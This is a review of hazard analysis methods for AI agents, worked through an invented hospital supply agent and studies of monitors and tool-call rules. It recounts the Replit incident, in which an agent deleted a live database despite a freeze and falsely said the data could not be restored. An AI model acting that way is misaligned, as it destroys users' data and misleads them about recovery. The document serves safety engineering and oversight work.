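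The analysis relies entirely on public documents. Carlucci and colleagues had not expected these to contain enough detail to construct a plausible control structure, but they did. However, FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, and the documents describe how a company intends them to work. The paper therefore shows how the four patterns could arise but gives no evidence that they have arisen at any company.

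Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their findings. Estimating severity and likelihood would require records of how often problems occur and models of their consequences, and neither is public for AI companies. They argue that scores based on public documents alone would look more precise than they are, so they leave the ranking to companies that have their own incident histories and monitoring data.

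### Calculating a score for a path of failures

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, take the opposite approach and propose a formula. They first describe a failure as a path through seven layers: physical equipment, sensors, data, computing, actions, surroundings and timing. At each step, something is corrupted, late, missing, repeated, or misused through its connection to another part. They then calculate a score for the path with a formula called FRIESA-K:

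Risk = (F × R × E × S × A) ÷ K

The table explains the inputs and how the hospital might obtain them for the cancelled catheter order.

| Input | Meaning | Possible source at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| F, frequency | How often the threat arises | A record of how often nurses switch storerooms |
| R, reachability | Whether the threat can reach this path | The list of data sources, which omits the storeroom |
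| E, exploitability | How feasible the failure is once the threat is there | Trials that include the switch |
| S, severity | How bad the final outcome is | Judgement, with no agreed unit |
| A, amplification | How far the harm spreads | Judgement about effects on other wards |
| K, control effectiveness | How much the safeguards reduce the risk | Trials with and without each safeguard |

The names reflect the formula's focus on security. Karim and colleagues assume an adversary is trying to cause the failure, so the hospital has to reinterpret "threat" as an ordinary change in the nurses' habits.

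K, the most original part, measures how much the safeguards reduce the chance of reaching a catastrophic state before a deadline. Analysts estimate that chance with a Markov model, in which the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic at rates they supply. K is the chance without the safeguards divided by the chance with them, so a K of 2 means that the safeguards halve it. K accounts for delay because a safeguard that responds after the deadline does not raise it.

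Karim and colleagues try the formula on a warehouse robot that must stop before a collision and a banking agent that processes loan documents. Both have a deadline of 0.75 seconds. For the robot, K is 1.53 and the chance of catastrophe with safeguards is 51 per cent, which implies about 77 per cent without them. The robot's risk score is about 2.56 million and the banking agent's is about 0.97 million. Karim and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparison and don't correspond to money or physical damage.

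Even the comparison depends mainly on the paper's assumed values. The robot's score is 2.65 times the banking agent's, and the product of its assigned severity and amplification values is 2.64 times the banking agent's. The remaining inputs almost cancel out, so the formula largely returns the judgement that a collision is worse than a mishandled loan. The paper also reports 5,000 simulated runs for each case, but these use the same assumed values and can't confirm them.

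The 0.75-second deadline is also a poor fit for office work. Karim and colleagues include a separate penalty for time the system spends in a degraded state that no one can see, which describes the catheter problem well. This penalty is too small to matter over 0.75 seconds, but they report that it became the largest part of the score in a medical example with a 12-hour deadline. The supply agent would need a deadline of weeks, and the hospital would have to estimate how quickly its staff detect and correct problems over that time.

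Errors in these estimates multiply. If each of the five inputs in the numerator could be wrong by a factor of two, the score could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that experts assigned the current values and that the formula treats the inputs as independent. They leave calibration with real data to future work.

The hospital could still use K without the rest of the formula. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly cancelled the catheter order 80 per cent of the time when the nurses had switched storerooms. If the pharmacist approves every request, the rate stays at 80 per cent and K is 1. If the ordering software requires a hand count of both storerooms before each cancellation and the rate falls to 8 per cent, K is 10. The team can compare the two safeguards without knowing how often the nurses switch storerooms, because neither safeguard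 changes how often they do.

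## How well the methods find hazards, and which to choose

The hospital can compare safeguards against the cancelled catheter order only because somebody has found that hazard. Researchers have tested how well different methods find hazards by applying several to the same system and comparing the results. The two direct comparisons below used trains, cars and aircraft. The evidence from machine learning is mainly interviews and case studies.

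### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: the controller for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, or the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. At the end of each analysis, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

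| Average over the three systems | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The types included missing inputs, missing feedback and wrong outputs. STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA, but on these averages the groups listed about 10 per cent more requirements per minute with it. The students also thought STPA was more applicable to software than FMEA was, but saw no clear difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use.

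Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of all the requirements that a method finds. Nobody had a complete list of requirements for these systems, so they divided each method's count by the total for all three methods. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, so either the lists had no requirements in common or the total counted shared requirements more than once. Either way, the score measures each list's length relative to the others. A method could score 44 per cent and still miss most of the dangers, and a trivial requirement counts as much as a vital one.

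The second row may slightly favour STPA, because some of the types come from a classification in Leveson's own book. The comparison also depends on nine lists, one for each combination of method and system, so one unusually productive session could noticeably raise a method's average. But the students didn't know the hypotheses, and every group used every method, so STPA's lead can't be explained by one group being stronger overall.

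### Two analysts and one braking system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher had analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. Another, who had not read the results, carried out an FMEA from the same documents. The researchers estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

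The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21, making 30 different hazards in all. The article's text lists 13 hazards as shared and 9 as found only by STPA, but its detailed table leaves 11 STPA hazards without a match. The figures differ because the FMEA split two of the STPA hazards into two rows each. If each pair counts as one hazard, the methods shared 11, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8.

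By the researchers' matching, only STPA identified the hazard of the car braking unnecessarily. Only FMEA identified that manual braking might fail to take over from automatic braking, or that an attacker might imitate a sensor. Both methods found many software errors, although some earlier papers had claimed that FMEA could not find them. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late and missing signals. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complemented each other.

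We can use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. STPA found 22 of the 30 hazards and FMEA found 19, with 11 in common. If all hazards were equally easy to find and the analyses were independent, the total would be about 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38, so about eight would be missing from both lists. This estimate is too low if both analysts tended to find the same obvious hazards, and too high if the methods directed them to different places. It is still a better guess than assuming that the two lists include every hazard.

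Only one person applied each method, so differences in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start with the same information are unlikely to reach the same results. But they had no part in developing STPA, and they point out that its developers had been involved in earlier comparisons that favoured it.

### What this can show about agents

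Neither comparison tested an AI agent or a plan that runs for weeks. The doors, brakes and collision warnings all had a defined purpose, and the analysts had documents describing how each system worked. An instruction such as "cut waste" gives an analyst much less to start from. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also report how many requirement types each method covered, but not how well it found missing inputs.

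STPA's lead may be larger for agents, because it can find hazards that don't involve a failure and it prompts the team to work out what each controller needs to know. But the team needs an accurate description of the system to draw the control structure, and for an agent that description is often incomplete. We can't tell from the comparisons which effect is stronger.

The finding most likely to carry over is that one analysis misses many hazards that another would find. A hospital that does a single FMEA or STPA should expect gaps, because two analyses produced quite different lists even for the braking system, which was simpler and better documented than the supply agent.

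### First impressions from 30 practitioners

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews took place between June and August 2022. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for about ten minutes.

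They liked the structure of both methods. Many already had some familiarity with processes like FMEA, and some appreciated that STPA starts with harm to people and gives four definite ways in which an action can be unsafe. They also expected several difficulties:

- A researcher had found it very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, and others didn't know where to draw its boundary.
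- They could divide a product into functions but not the model inside it, because its abilities have no clear boundaries.
- They could easily name failure modes but doubted that they could name all of them.
- They couldn't rate likelihood with any confidence. One researcher would not know whether a concern was 10 or 90 per cent likely.
- They wanted guidance on whose losses to count when the interests of the company, its users and society differed.

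The supply agent raises most of the same problems. Its developers, for example, could describe the ordering software in detail without knowing that a second storeroom exists.

Some obstacles had little to do with the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and an analysis can delay a launch. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Many people wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would commit to learning it, and the evidence from Stuttgart and the braking system would probably not have persuaded them.

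Only two of the 30 people were engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering. Their reactions to a short explanation are useful evidence about what could stop a company from adopting the methods, but not about how well the methods would work after proper training.

### Image generators, a sepsis alarm and an insulin pump

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), some of the same researchers, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, applied FMEA and STPA themselves to text-to-image models. They examined how developers prepare the training data and combine the image model with other models, and how people use the product. With both methods they found functional, social and ethical problems, although neither was designed for social or ethical ones. Many of the problems came from interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams, so testing the image model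 alone would probably miss them.

The group later preferred STPA, which they found more structured and better at including the way a company organises its work. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), using three cases:

| System | Who acts | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | A doctor, after an alert | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
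| Automatic insulin dosing | The system, without a person's approval | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Image generation for storyboards | An artist, using the system as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

The researchers could use all four stages of STPA but had to adapt them. They widened the list of losses to include, for example, loss of privacy and creativity. Their analysis covered both the development and use of each system, because developers can control the data and tests but have little direct control over what a model learns. They also added scenarios in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than people update its safeguards.

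The guideline adds a useful checklist. Any controller must have a goal with its limits, actions that can achieve the goal, timely information about the process it controls, and an understanding of how that process works. Before imagining any accidents, an analyst at the hospital could use the checklist to find the undefined term "waste" and the gap in the stock data.

The insulin system is the case most like an agent, since it adjusts doses by itself and can change its behaviour as it learns. But it has a narrow task and a few measurable inputs, and the researchers say that none of their cases involves agentic AI. They checked their results against published research and with experts, but did not compare them with an independent analysis. PHASE, like Mylius's study of a research agent, therefore shows that analysts can use STPA on AI, but does not show what share of the hazards they find.

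### Whether another team would find the same hazards

None of these studies had two analysts or teams independently apply the same method to the same system, so they don't measure how repeatable the methods are. The sepsis alert in PHASE illustrates why results could differ. The alert system controls doctors' decisions if the hospital requires them to follow the alert, but only provides information if they can ignore it. An analyst who reads the official policy and one who watches the doctors at work could therefore draw different control structures for the same ward.

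At our invented hospital, one analyst might leave the nurses out of the control structure because they give the agent no instructions. Another might include them because they determine which shelves the stock comes from. Only the second is likely to find the catheter scenario. The first analyst can't discover the omission by applying the four types of unsafe control action, since they apply only to actions already on the diagram.

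PHASE recommends that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. It makes sense for them to draw their diagrams separately before they meet, because a group that starts with one diagram can easily miss whatever that diagram leaves out. Each difference between the diagrams then gives the team a specific fact to check, such as whether the nurses ever use another storeroom.

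Two analysts can agree because both overlooked the same hazard, so repeatability doesn't show completeness. A real hospital could test completeness using past incidents. It would give people who had never heard of an incident a description of the system from before it happened, then check whether they found it. To count as a match, an entry would have to be specific enough to suggest a safeguard, because "the agent makes a bad decision" would match almost any accident. This test would favour hazards that have already caused trouble, so it couldn't measure how well a method finds new ones.

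### How much work it takes

The Stuttgart students finished an STPA in under two hours, but they had simple systems and prepared documents. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time on STPA for five months. That is about 43 working days in total if each spent one day a week on it, or about 108 if each spent half the week. The favourable account of the pilot comes from Google's engineers, so it is evidence that users at a large software company considered the method worthwhile. It doesn't show what they would have found by spending the same time on FMEA.

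Analyzing the supply agent takes less work than analyzing a large software service. Suppose the team examines the agent's orders, cancellations and emails, the pharmacist's approvals and rejections, and the ward manager's instructions and decisions to stop the agent. These seven actions and four types of unsafe control action give 28 combinations, although many will need to be examined in several contexts. Finding out how the ward really works will take longer, and could mean a week of watching the nurses.

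An FMEA can also take a lot of time. If five people spend five minutes on each of 100 rows, they use about 42 person-hours. Examining the agent's five functions instead of every component, with four rows per function, would cut the worksheet to 20 rows and the time to about 8 person-hours.

### Language models as assistants

A language model can draft an analysis in far less time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool in which a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply, so it can't skip any. However, if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no slots for it.

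The researchers ran the tool with five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds for four of the five models, the totals usually varied by no more than 12 per cent. The choice of model therefore affected the length of the analysis much more than the random seed did. The paper doesn't compare the results with analyses by human experts, so the longer list may contain more real hazards, more repetition or both.

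Even comparing the lists was difficult. The tool at first reported that the models disagreed completely, because they had used different names for the same controllers. A newer version looked for shared words but still missed many items that the models had worded differently. Comparing meanings instead raised the match rate for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points. Anyone who measures agreement between human analysts will face the same problem, since "the ward runs short" and "insufficient stock" can describe the same hazard.

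The paper's STPA of the tool itself found hazards such as unlogged calls to the model. Such a tool can also cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or write a constraint too vague to test. Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off early, and the software recorded those slots as "not applicable". The log keeps a trace of this, but someone who read only the analysis could mistake a technical fault for a safe action.

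The researchers wrote 29 principles based on this analysis and their general rules for good STPA. Twenty-one cover the content of an analysis, and eight cover its management, such as recording every call to the model. They then checked how many of the principles appeared when models analysed the tool without a person's help. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the content principles and all eight management principles, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered 12 content principles and three management principles. Software scored the results by looking for key phrases, so a match shows that an analysis mentions a subject but not that it handles the subject correctly.

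In 20 test requests designed to provoke problems such as invented citations and overconfidence, adding the 21 specific principles on content to the prompt raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect, with a score of 1.05.

Another apparent success disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings. In an early run, the full set of instructions had seemed to make the models cover all eight management principles. In the repeat, the models covered three with the full instructions and six with no instructions. The researchers reported this openly. It is a good reason not to judge an assistant by a single run.

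A hospital could reasonably use a model to suggest additional hazards after its own team has made a list, but using it to remove entries or determine that the analysis is complete would be risky. A model given only the official description of the supply agent has no information about the unconnected storeroom, and neither does the agent, so the nurse is a better source for that.

### The case against FMEA and HAZOP

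Some analysts would leave out both older methods because both need a stated function or intent, which an agent with a vague goal may not have. A team could fill in 100 rows, assign an action to each, and still miss the catheter scenario, and the finished worksheet could give the hospital false confidence. For their study of loss of control at an AI company, Carlucci and colleagues chose methods that examine the whole system over FMEA.

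This is a strong argument against relying on FMEA or HAZOP alone, but a weaker one against using them at all. Agents also send duplicate orders, misread results and report deliveries that never came. The team already knows about these failures, and a short worksheet helps it decide which to fix first, which STPA doesn't do by itself. The FMEA of the braking system also found eight hazards that the STPA missed, so dropping FMEA can make an analysis less complete.

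The choice should depend on what the agent can do. If the supply agent only drafted orders for a clerk to check, a short FMEA and a few guide words for its inputs would probably be enough. But the agent can cancel orders that patients depend on, so the hospital should start with STPA, use HAZOP's guide words to examine each piece of feedback in the control structure, and then rank the ordinary failures in an FMEA. If time is short, it should limit the STPA to the actions that could kill a patient.

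| | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Stated functions and some evidence for the ratings | A stated intent for each step or input | Agreed losses and people who know how the work is really done |
| Vague goals | Finds little until somebody defines the right outcome | Finds departures from the goal once somebody has defined it | Finds actions that could cause a loss even if they follow the instruction |
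| Missing inputs | Records known gaps as causes of failure | Finds absent, late, partial or wrong data for the inputs the team has listed | Finds information that a controller needs and doesn't receive |
| Long plans | Rates single failures that may happen many times | Finds late, early or repeated steps | Finds actions at the wrong time or for too long, and supervisors who act too late |
| What it misses | Harm without a failure, and most combinations of failures | Inputs nobody listed, and an intent that was wrong from the start | Controllers and contexts nobody thought of, and how likely each scenario is |
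| When to combine it | Add STPA if the agent can cause serious harm by itself | Use it inside an STPA to check each piece of feedback | Add FMEA to rank the ordinary failures |

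## From hazards to safeguards, monitoring and repeat analysis

These methods make the ward safer only if the hospital acts on the results. The team writes a requirement for each finding it wants to address, turns the requirement into a rule that software can check, and tests the rule.

The STPA of the catheter order produced a requirement that nobody cancel a standing order based on a usage figure that leaves out any place the ward keeps the item. Software can't check this yet, because the ordering system has no list of those places. The hospital therefore makes a register of where it keeps each item. The ordering system then rejects a cancellation unless it has two recent counts, a week apart, from every place the register lists for that item.

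The team can test the rule on a simulated ward where the nurses have switched storerooms. The team first submits the catheter cancellation without a count of the other storeroom, which the system should reject. It then submits a cancellation with complete counts that show a real surplus, which the system should accept. This second test would catch a rule that blocked everything. The team should also leave the other storeroom off the register and repeat the first test. The system will then accept the dangerous cancellation, which shows how much the rule depends on the register.

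### Two requirements for a calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues applied the same method to their calendar agent, which disclosed a user's medical appointment to coworkers. The agent has tools for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. Their analysis led to two requirements. Emails about an event may include only its essential details, with no private information unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

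A language model could try to follow both, but it would have to judge what is "private" each time and could get it wrong. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrote the requirements as specifications:

1. All details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it, and anything derived from those details is at least as private. An email must leave out whatever is private to its recipient.
2. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

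The first specification doesn't require anyone to recognise that an appointment's title is sensitive. The colleagues aren't attending the appointment, so the specification bars its details from their email, whether the user is seeing a doctor or getting a haircut. The second specification depends only on the order of tool calls, which software can read from a log.

Software outside the agent would then intercept every tool call and apply four kinds of rule:

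| Kind of rule | Effect | Use in the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops a forbidden action | No private details in an email |
| Require | Makes a further action compulsory | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allow | Lets a safe action through without a question | The first notice to each attendee |
| Confirm | Asks the user to decide | Whether an email may include private information |

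A badly chosen rule can make the agent useless. Developers could prevent the leak by blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so this rule would also block the notices needed to meet the second requirement. Hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email would satisfy both requirements.

### What the formal check proves

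To apply these rules, the software needs information about which data are private and which tools can send data outside. Doshi and colleagues propose adding compulsory labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The labels would cover what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is verified. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user.

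They then described the agent, tools and labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for any that break a specification. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

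This proves that no leak is possible in the model within that number of steps. Even 300 clean trials can't give the same assurance. But the proof applies to a real agent only under several assumptions:

- The labels are correct. If a tool labels the medical appointment "public", the software will let its title through.
- Each tool does only what its label declares.
- Every tool call passes through the checking software.
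- No leak requires more steps than the analyser examined.

Doshi and colleagues think that companies can probably trust the labels on their own tools, but that outside tools may need certification or a trusted supplier. They had not yet built the checking software, so they had no results from a working agent. The check also doesn't cover whether the agent moved the right meeting.

### Rules on a working agent

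*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls, tested on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, and files and documents. A language model translated the written policies into formal rules, which the researchers checked clause by clause. One airline rule lets the agent cancel a booking only after another tool call has confirmed that the passenger hasn't taken any of the flights. The agent drafts a plan, a program checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor then blocks any tool call that would break one.

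The agents broke no rules with any of the four language models tested. However, the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the result doesn't show that the rules were complete. Writing the rules took a few hours for each group of tasks, and when the researchers audited the results, they found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out.

Full compliance required the monitor. On the airline tasks, two models with checked plans but no monitor still committed 12 and 22 violations.

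The effect on usefulness varied. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test:

| Tasks | Finished with a written policy only | Finished without breaking a rule, written policy only | Finished with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict. The first two rows support this, since the checked plan also guided the agent towards the right steps. In the third row, the agent finished more tasks properly but fewer tasks overall, which would look like a loss if judged only by the completion rate. The airline tasks also cost about $0.80 each instead of $0.32.

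The system relies on its tools working as described and stops the task if a result contradicts the tool's description. This check wouldn't help with the hospital's stock data, because a usage of 2 catheters a day is a valid result.

### Four safeguards for the supply agent

The hospital's team can now choose safeguards for the hazards it found:

| Safeguard | Kind of rule | Main hazard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
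| A pharmacist approves cancellations of emergency items | Confirm | H1, not enough stock | Plant bad requests and count how many the pharmacist rejects |
| A nurse must answer a question when stock data are absent | Require | H1, not enough stock | Remove one storeroom's count and submit a cancellation |
| The manager approves spending above a weekly limit | Confirm | H3, too much stock | Split a large purchase into ten small orders |
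| The manager renews the instruction each week | Require | H1 and H3 | Let the instruction lapse and see which actions stop |

The team's earlier plan sent all 12 monthly cancellations to the pharmacist. If the rule about counts protects ordinary supplies, the pharmacist can review only emergency items, perhaps one request a month. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead to habituation and fatigue, so a short list is safer as long as it is complete. At worst, a delayed approval usually means a few more expired packs. To discourage approval by habit, the request should show how often patients have needed the drug as well as how often it has expired.

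The ordering system has to trigger the compulsory question. If a count is missing, the system rejects the cancellation and sends the question to a nurse. If all 12 cancellations need two hand counts of the other storeroom, at five minutes each, staff spend two hours a month counting. The savings also arrive at least a week later. A busy nurse might re-enter last week's figure instead of counting, so a colleague should occasionally repeat a count. The rule must not delay new orders, because that could cause the shortage the rule is meant to prevent.

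A spending limit is easier to enforce but can cause harm. Suppose the ward normally spends $4,000 a week and the limit is $6,000. In an unusually busy week, it might need $7,000 of supplies. Orders above the limit should therefore go to the manager for approval, with emergency items exempt. If the manager gets three requests a year, they will probably read each one. A limit of $4,000 would produce a request in about half the weeks, and the manager might soon approve them without reading them. Neither limit would catch a $200 duplicate order in a normal week.

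Weekly renewal shortens the planning horizon from about 300 actions to 70, but it lowers the monthly risk only if the manager notices a problem and corrects it. This safeguard is also the most vulnerable to habit, because the manager would press the same button 52 times a year. A question that needs a new answer each time, such as where nurses have been getting catheters this week, would help. If the manager is away and the instruction lapses, the agent should lose only its permission to cancel, so that routine orders continue.

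Together, the four safeguards would produce about 17 requests a month, compared with 300 if people had to approve every action. They don't cover recalled products or leaked information. For recalls, staff could enter each paper notice into the ordering system, which would then block the product. To prevent leaks, the hospital could allow only emails that use approved templates, an option Doshi and colleagues also suggest.

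### The database that Replit's agent deleted

We can also try the methods on a real incident. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a programming agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent also falsely reported that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin later found that the restore function worked, according to a Register article preserved as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025).

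According to SaaStr, the agent used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. It deleted the records after some of its queries returned nothing. Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive also acknowledges that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

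Most of this comes from Lemkin. The Stack points out that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and questions whether "production" is the right word for what it considers a hastily built pet project.

An FMEA row for the deletion could look like this, with ratings given as ranges because we have no failure data:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Call a tool to change the app during development |
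| Failure mode | Deletes live records |
| Effect | The business loses customer data, perhaps permanently |
| Cause | Development and live use share a database, and the agent has permission to delete |
| Existing safeguards | A written freeze and a restore function |
| Severity | 6–9, depending on whether the restore function works |
| Likelihood | 2–6 |
| Detectability | 9–10, because nobody reviews the command before it runs |
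| Risk priority number | 108–540 |

In STPA, the unsafe control action is that the agent runs a delete command without a person's approval while connected to a database of live records. The resulting hazard is that live records are missing or wrong. The team could write a second entry for the feedback, in which the agent reports that recovery is impossible when a usable backup exists. The user might then give up on recoverable data.

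The first entry leads to the constraint that the agent must not be able to delete live data during development. Separate development and production databases can enforce this, but a freeze written into the conversation can't. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit began introducing separate databases after the incident, and Replit now documents a separate production database for each published app. SaaStr notes that Replit's changes still don't seem to enforce a code freeze.

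We wrote these entries after the incident, so they show only that both methods can describe it. Before July 2025, the FMEA row might have been one of a hundred. Lemkin's team would probably have left it out, because they didn't know about the shared database. Replit's engineers did know, so they had a better chance of finding it. The later loss of PocketOS's live database suggests that this type of hazard is not unique to Replit.

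### CAST, the analysis after an accident

Investigators can use causal analysis based on system theory (CAST) to study an incident like this one. It has the same accident model as STPA, but it explains a loss that has already happened instead of looking for all the ways one could happen. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, which summarises Leveson's handbook, divides it into five steps:

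1. Define the system, the loss, the hazards and the safety constraints, and describe the events without assigning blame.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent the loss.
3. Examine each controller to find out why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or pressure to save money.
5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and check whether they worked.

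MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, but nothing on the aircraft had failed. The analysis, by a Comair pilot, goes beyond pilot error to the reasons for it. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway, and the crew's chart didn't show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but the airline hadn't included it in the crew's flight papers. A tired air traffic controller, working alone, cleared the aircraft for take-off without confirming which runway it was on.

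The same approach to the Replit incident gives a partial table:

| Controller | Responsibility | What went wrong | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Change the app without damaging live data | It deleted live records | Queries returned nothing, and its tools allowed deletion |
| Lemkin | Decide when the agent may make changes | He relied on a written freeze | He didn't know that development and live use shared a database |
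| Replit | Set safe permissions and provide working controls | It gave the agent access to live data and no documentation on recovery | The reports don't explain these choices |

The last row matters most because Replit's choices affected every customer, but outsiders can't complete it. The agent's own explanation doesn't help much either. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced text about having "panicked". A language model generates such an explanation the same way as any other text, so investigators need the prompts, tool calls and results to check it. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of agents' actions that could support both CAST and decisions about liability.

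Hindsight can also distort an investigation. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* warns that phrases such as "the operator didn't" usually depend on information that became clear only after the accident. Writing that Lemkin should have checked the database settings doesn't explain why it seemed safe to assume there were two databases.

### When to repeat the analysis

If a hospital has already done an STPA, a CAST investigation can show why it didn't prevent the loss. According to Ecosyste.ms, the analysts may have missed the scenario, the organisation may have lacked an effective safeguard, or the system may have changed since the analysis. The hospital can reduce the third problem by deciding in advance which changes require a repeat:

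| Change | Example at the hospital | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | Trials, likelihood ratings and tests of the safeguards |
| New tool | The agent can read the pharmacy's stock | The control structure and unsafe control actions |
| New permission | The agent may choose substitute products | Severity ratings and the rules on tool calls |
| Longer task | The manager renews the instruction monthly | The risk of accumulated error, and actions that come too late or last too long |
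| New instruction or working practice | The nurses use another storeroom | The controllers' information needs and the loss scenarios |
| Incident or near miss | The ward has to borrow catheters | A CAST investigation, then the parts of the STPA that missed the cause |

The hospital doesn't need to repeat the whole analysis each time, but it should test the new arrangement before the agent returns to work. In July 2026, OpenAI paused a long-running model, then restored it with monitoring of action sequences.

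The decision to change the model can be an unsafe control action. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed an app that recommends walking trails and found that its developers might install a new model without checking how it works with the app's other software. They also found that nothing ensured anyone would keep looking at the monitoring dashboard they had proposed as a safeguard. Repeating the analysis after adding a safeguard can reveal problems like this.

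In Hong and colleagues' analysis of the trail app, a language model suggested 1,159 hazards for less than $2, and the researchers and the model then reduced these to 50 distinct ones. People still had to judge which hazards mattered and which safeguards were practical, and this is likely to be the main work in a repeat analysis. The trail app was one worked example, with no comparison against an expert analysis.

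Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Nurses may start using a nearer storeroom without announcing it, and safeguards can weaken gradually. The team should therefore write down the assumptions behind each safeguard and choose a signal to monitor for each. For the catheters, the team could monitor recorded use per patient, a signal already identified in the FMEA, and set an alarm for when it falls by more than half. The team must also name who receives the alarm and set a time limit for responding. It should keep the number of signals small, since the monitors in Boston and colleagues' audit experiment produced thousands of findings that needed sorting.

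### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who didn't take part in the analysis should decide whether it is finished. A finished analysis is one that gives the hospital enough information to decide whether to use the agent, and it can still be wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detail a systems model contains, the greater the risk that people will take passing the analysis as proof of safety. The reviewer should look for evidence of each of these points:

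1. The losses include harm to people who never use the agent, and a named person has decided which losses take priority.
2. Someone who does the daily work has compared the control structure with what really happens.
3. The analysis lists what each controller needs to know, where it gets that information and what is missing.
4. Each unsafe control action describes the real state of the system and leads to a hazard on the list.
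5. Every rating has evidence behind it or appears as a range.
6. Every scenario that could kill or seriously injure someone has a safeguard, or a written reason for not having one.
7. Software outside the agent enforces the most important limits, and the team has tested them with both forbidden and legitimate actions.
8. The team has measured how many bad requests each human approver catches, and how many requests that person receives.
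9. Each important assumption has a warning signal and a person who can respond before harm occurs.
10. The report records the model, instruction, tools, permissions and task length that the team analysed, and the changes that require a repeat.
11. A named person with enough authority has accepted the remaining risk in writing and set a date to review it. If a patient could die, this should be the hospital's board, not a ward manager with a savings target.
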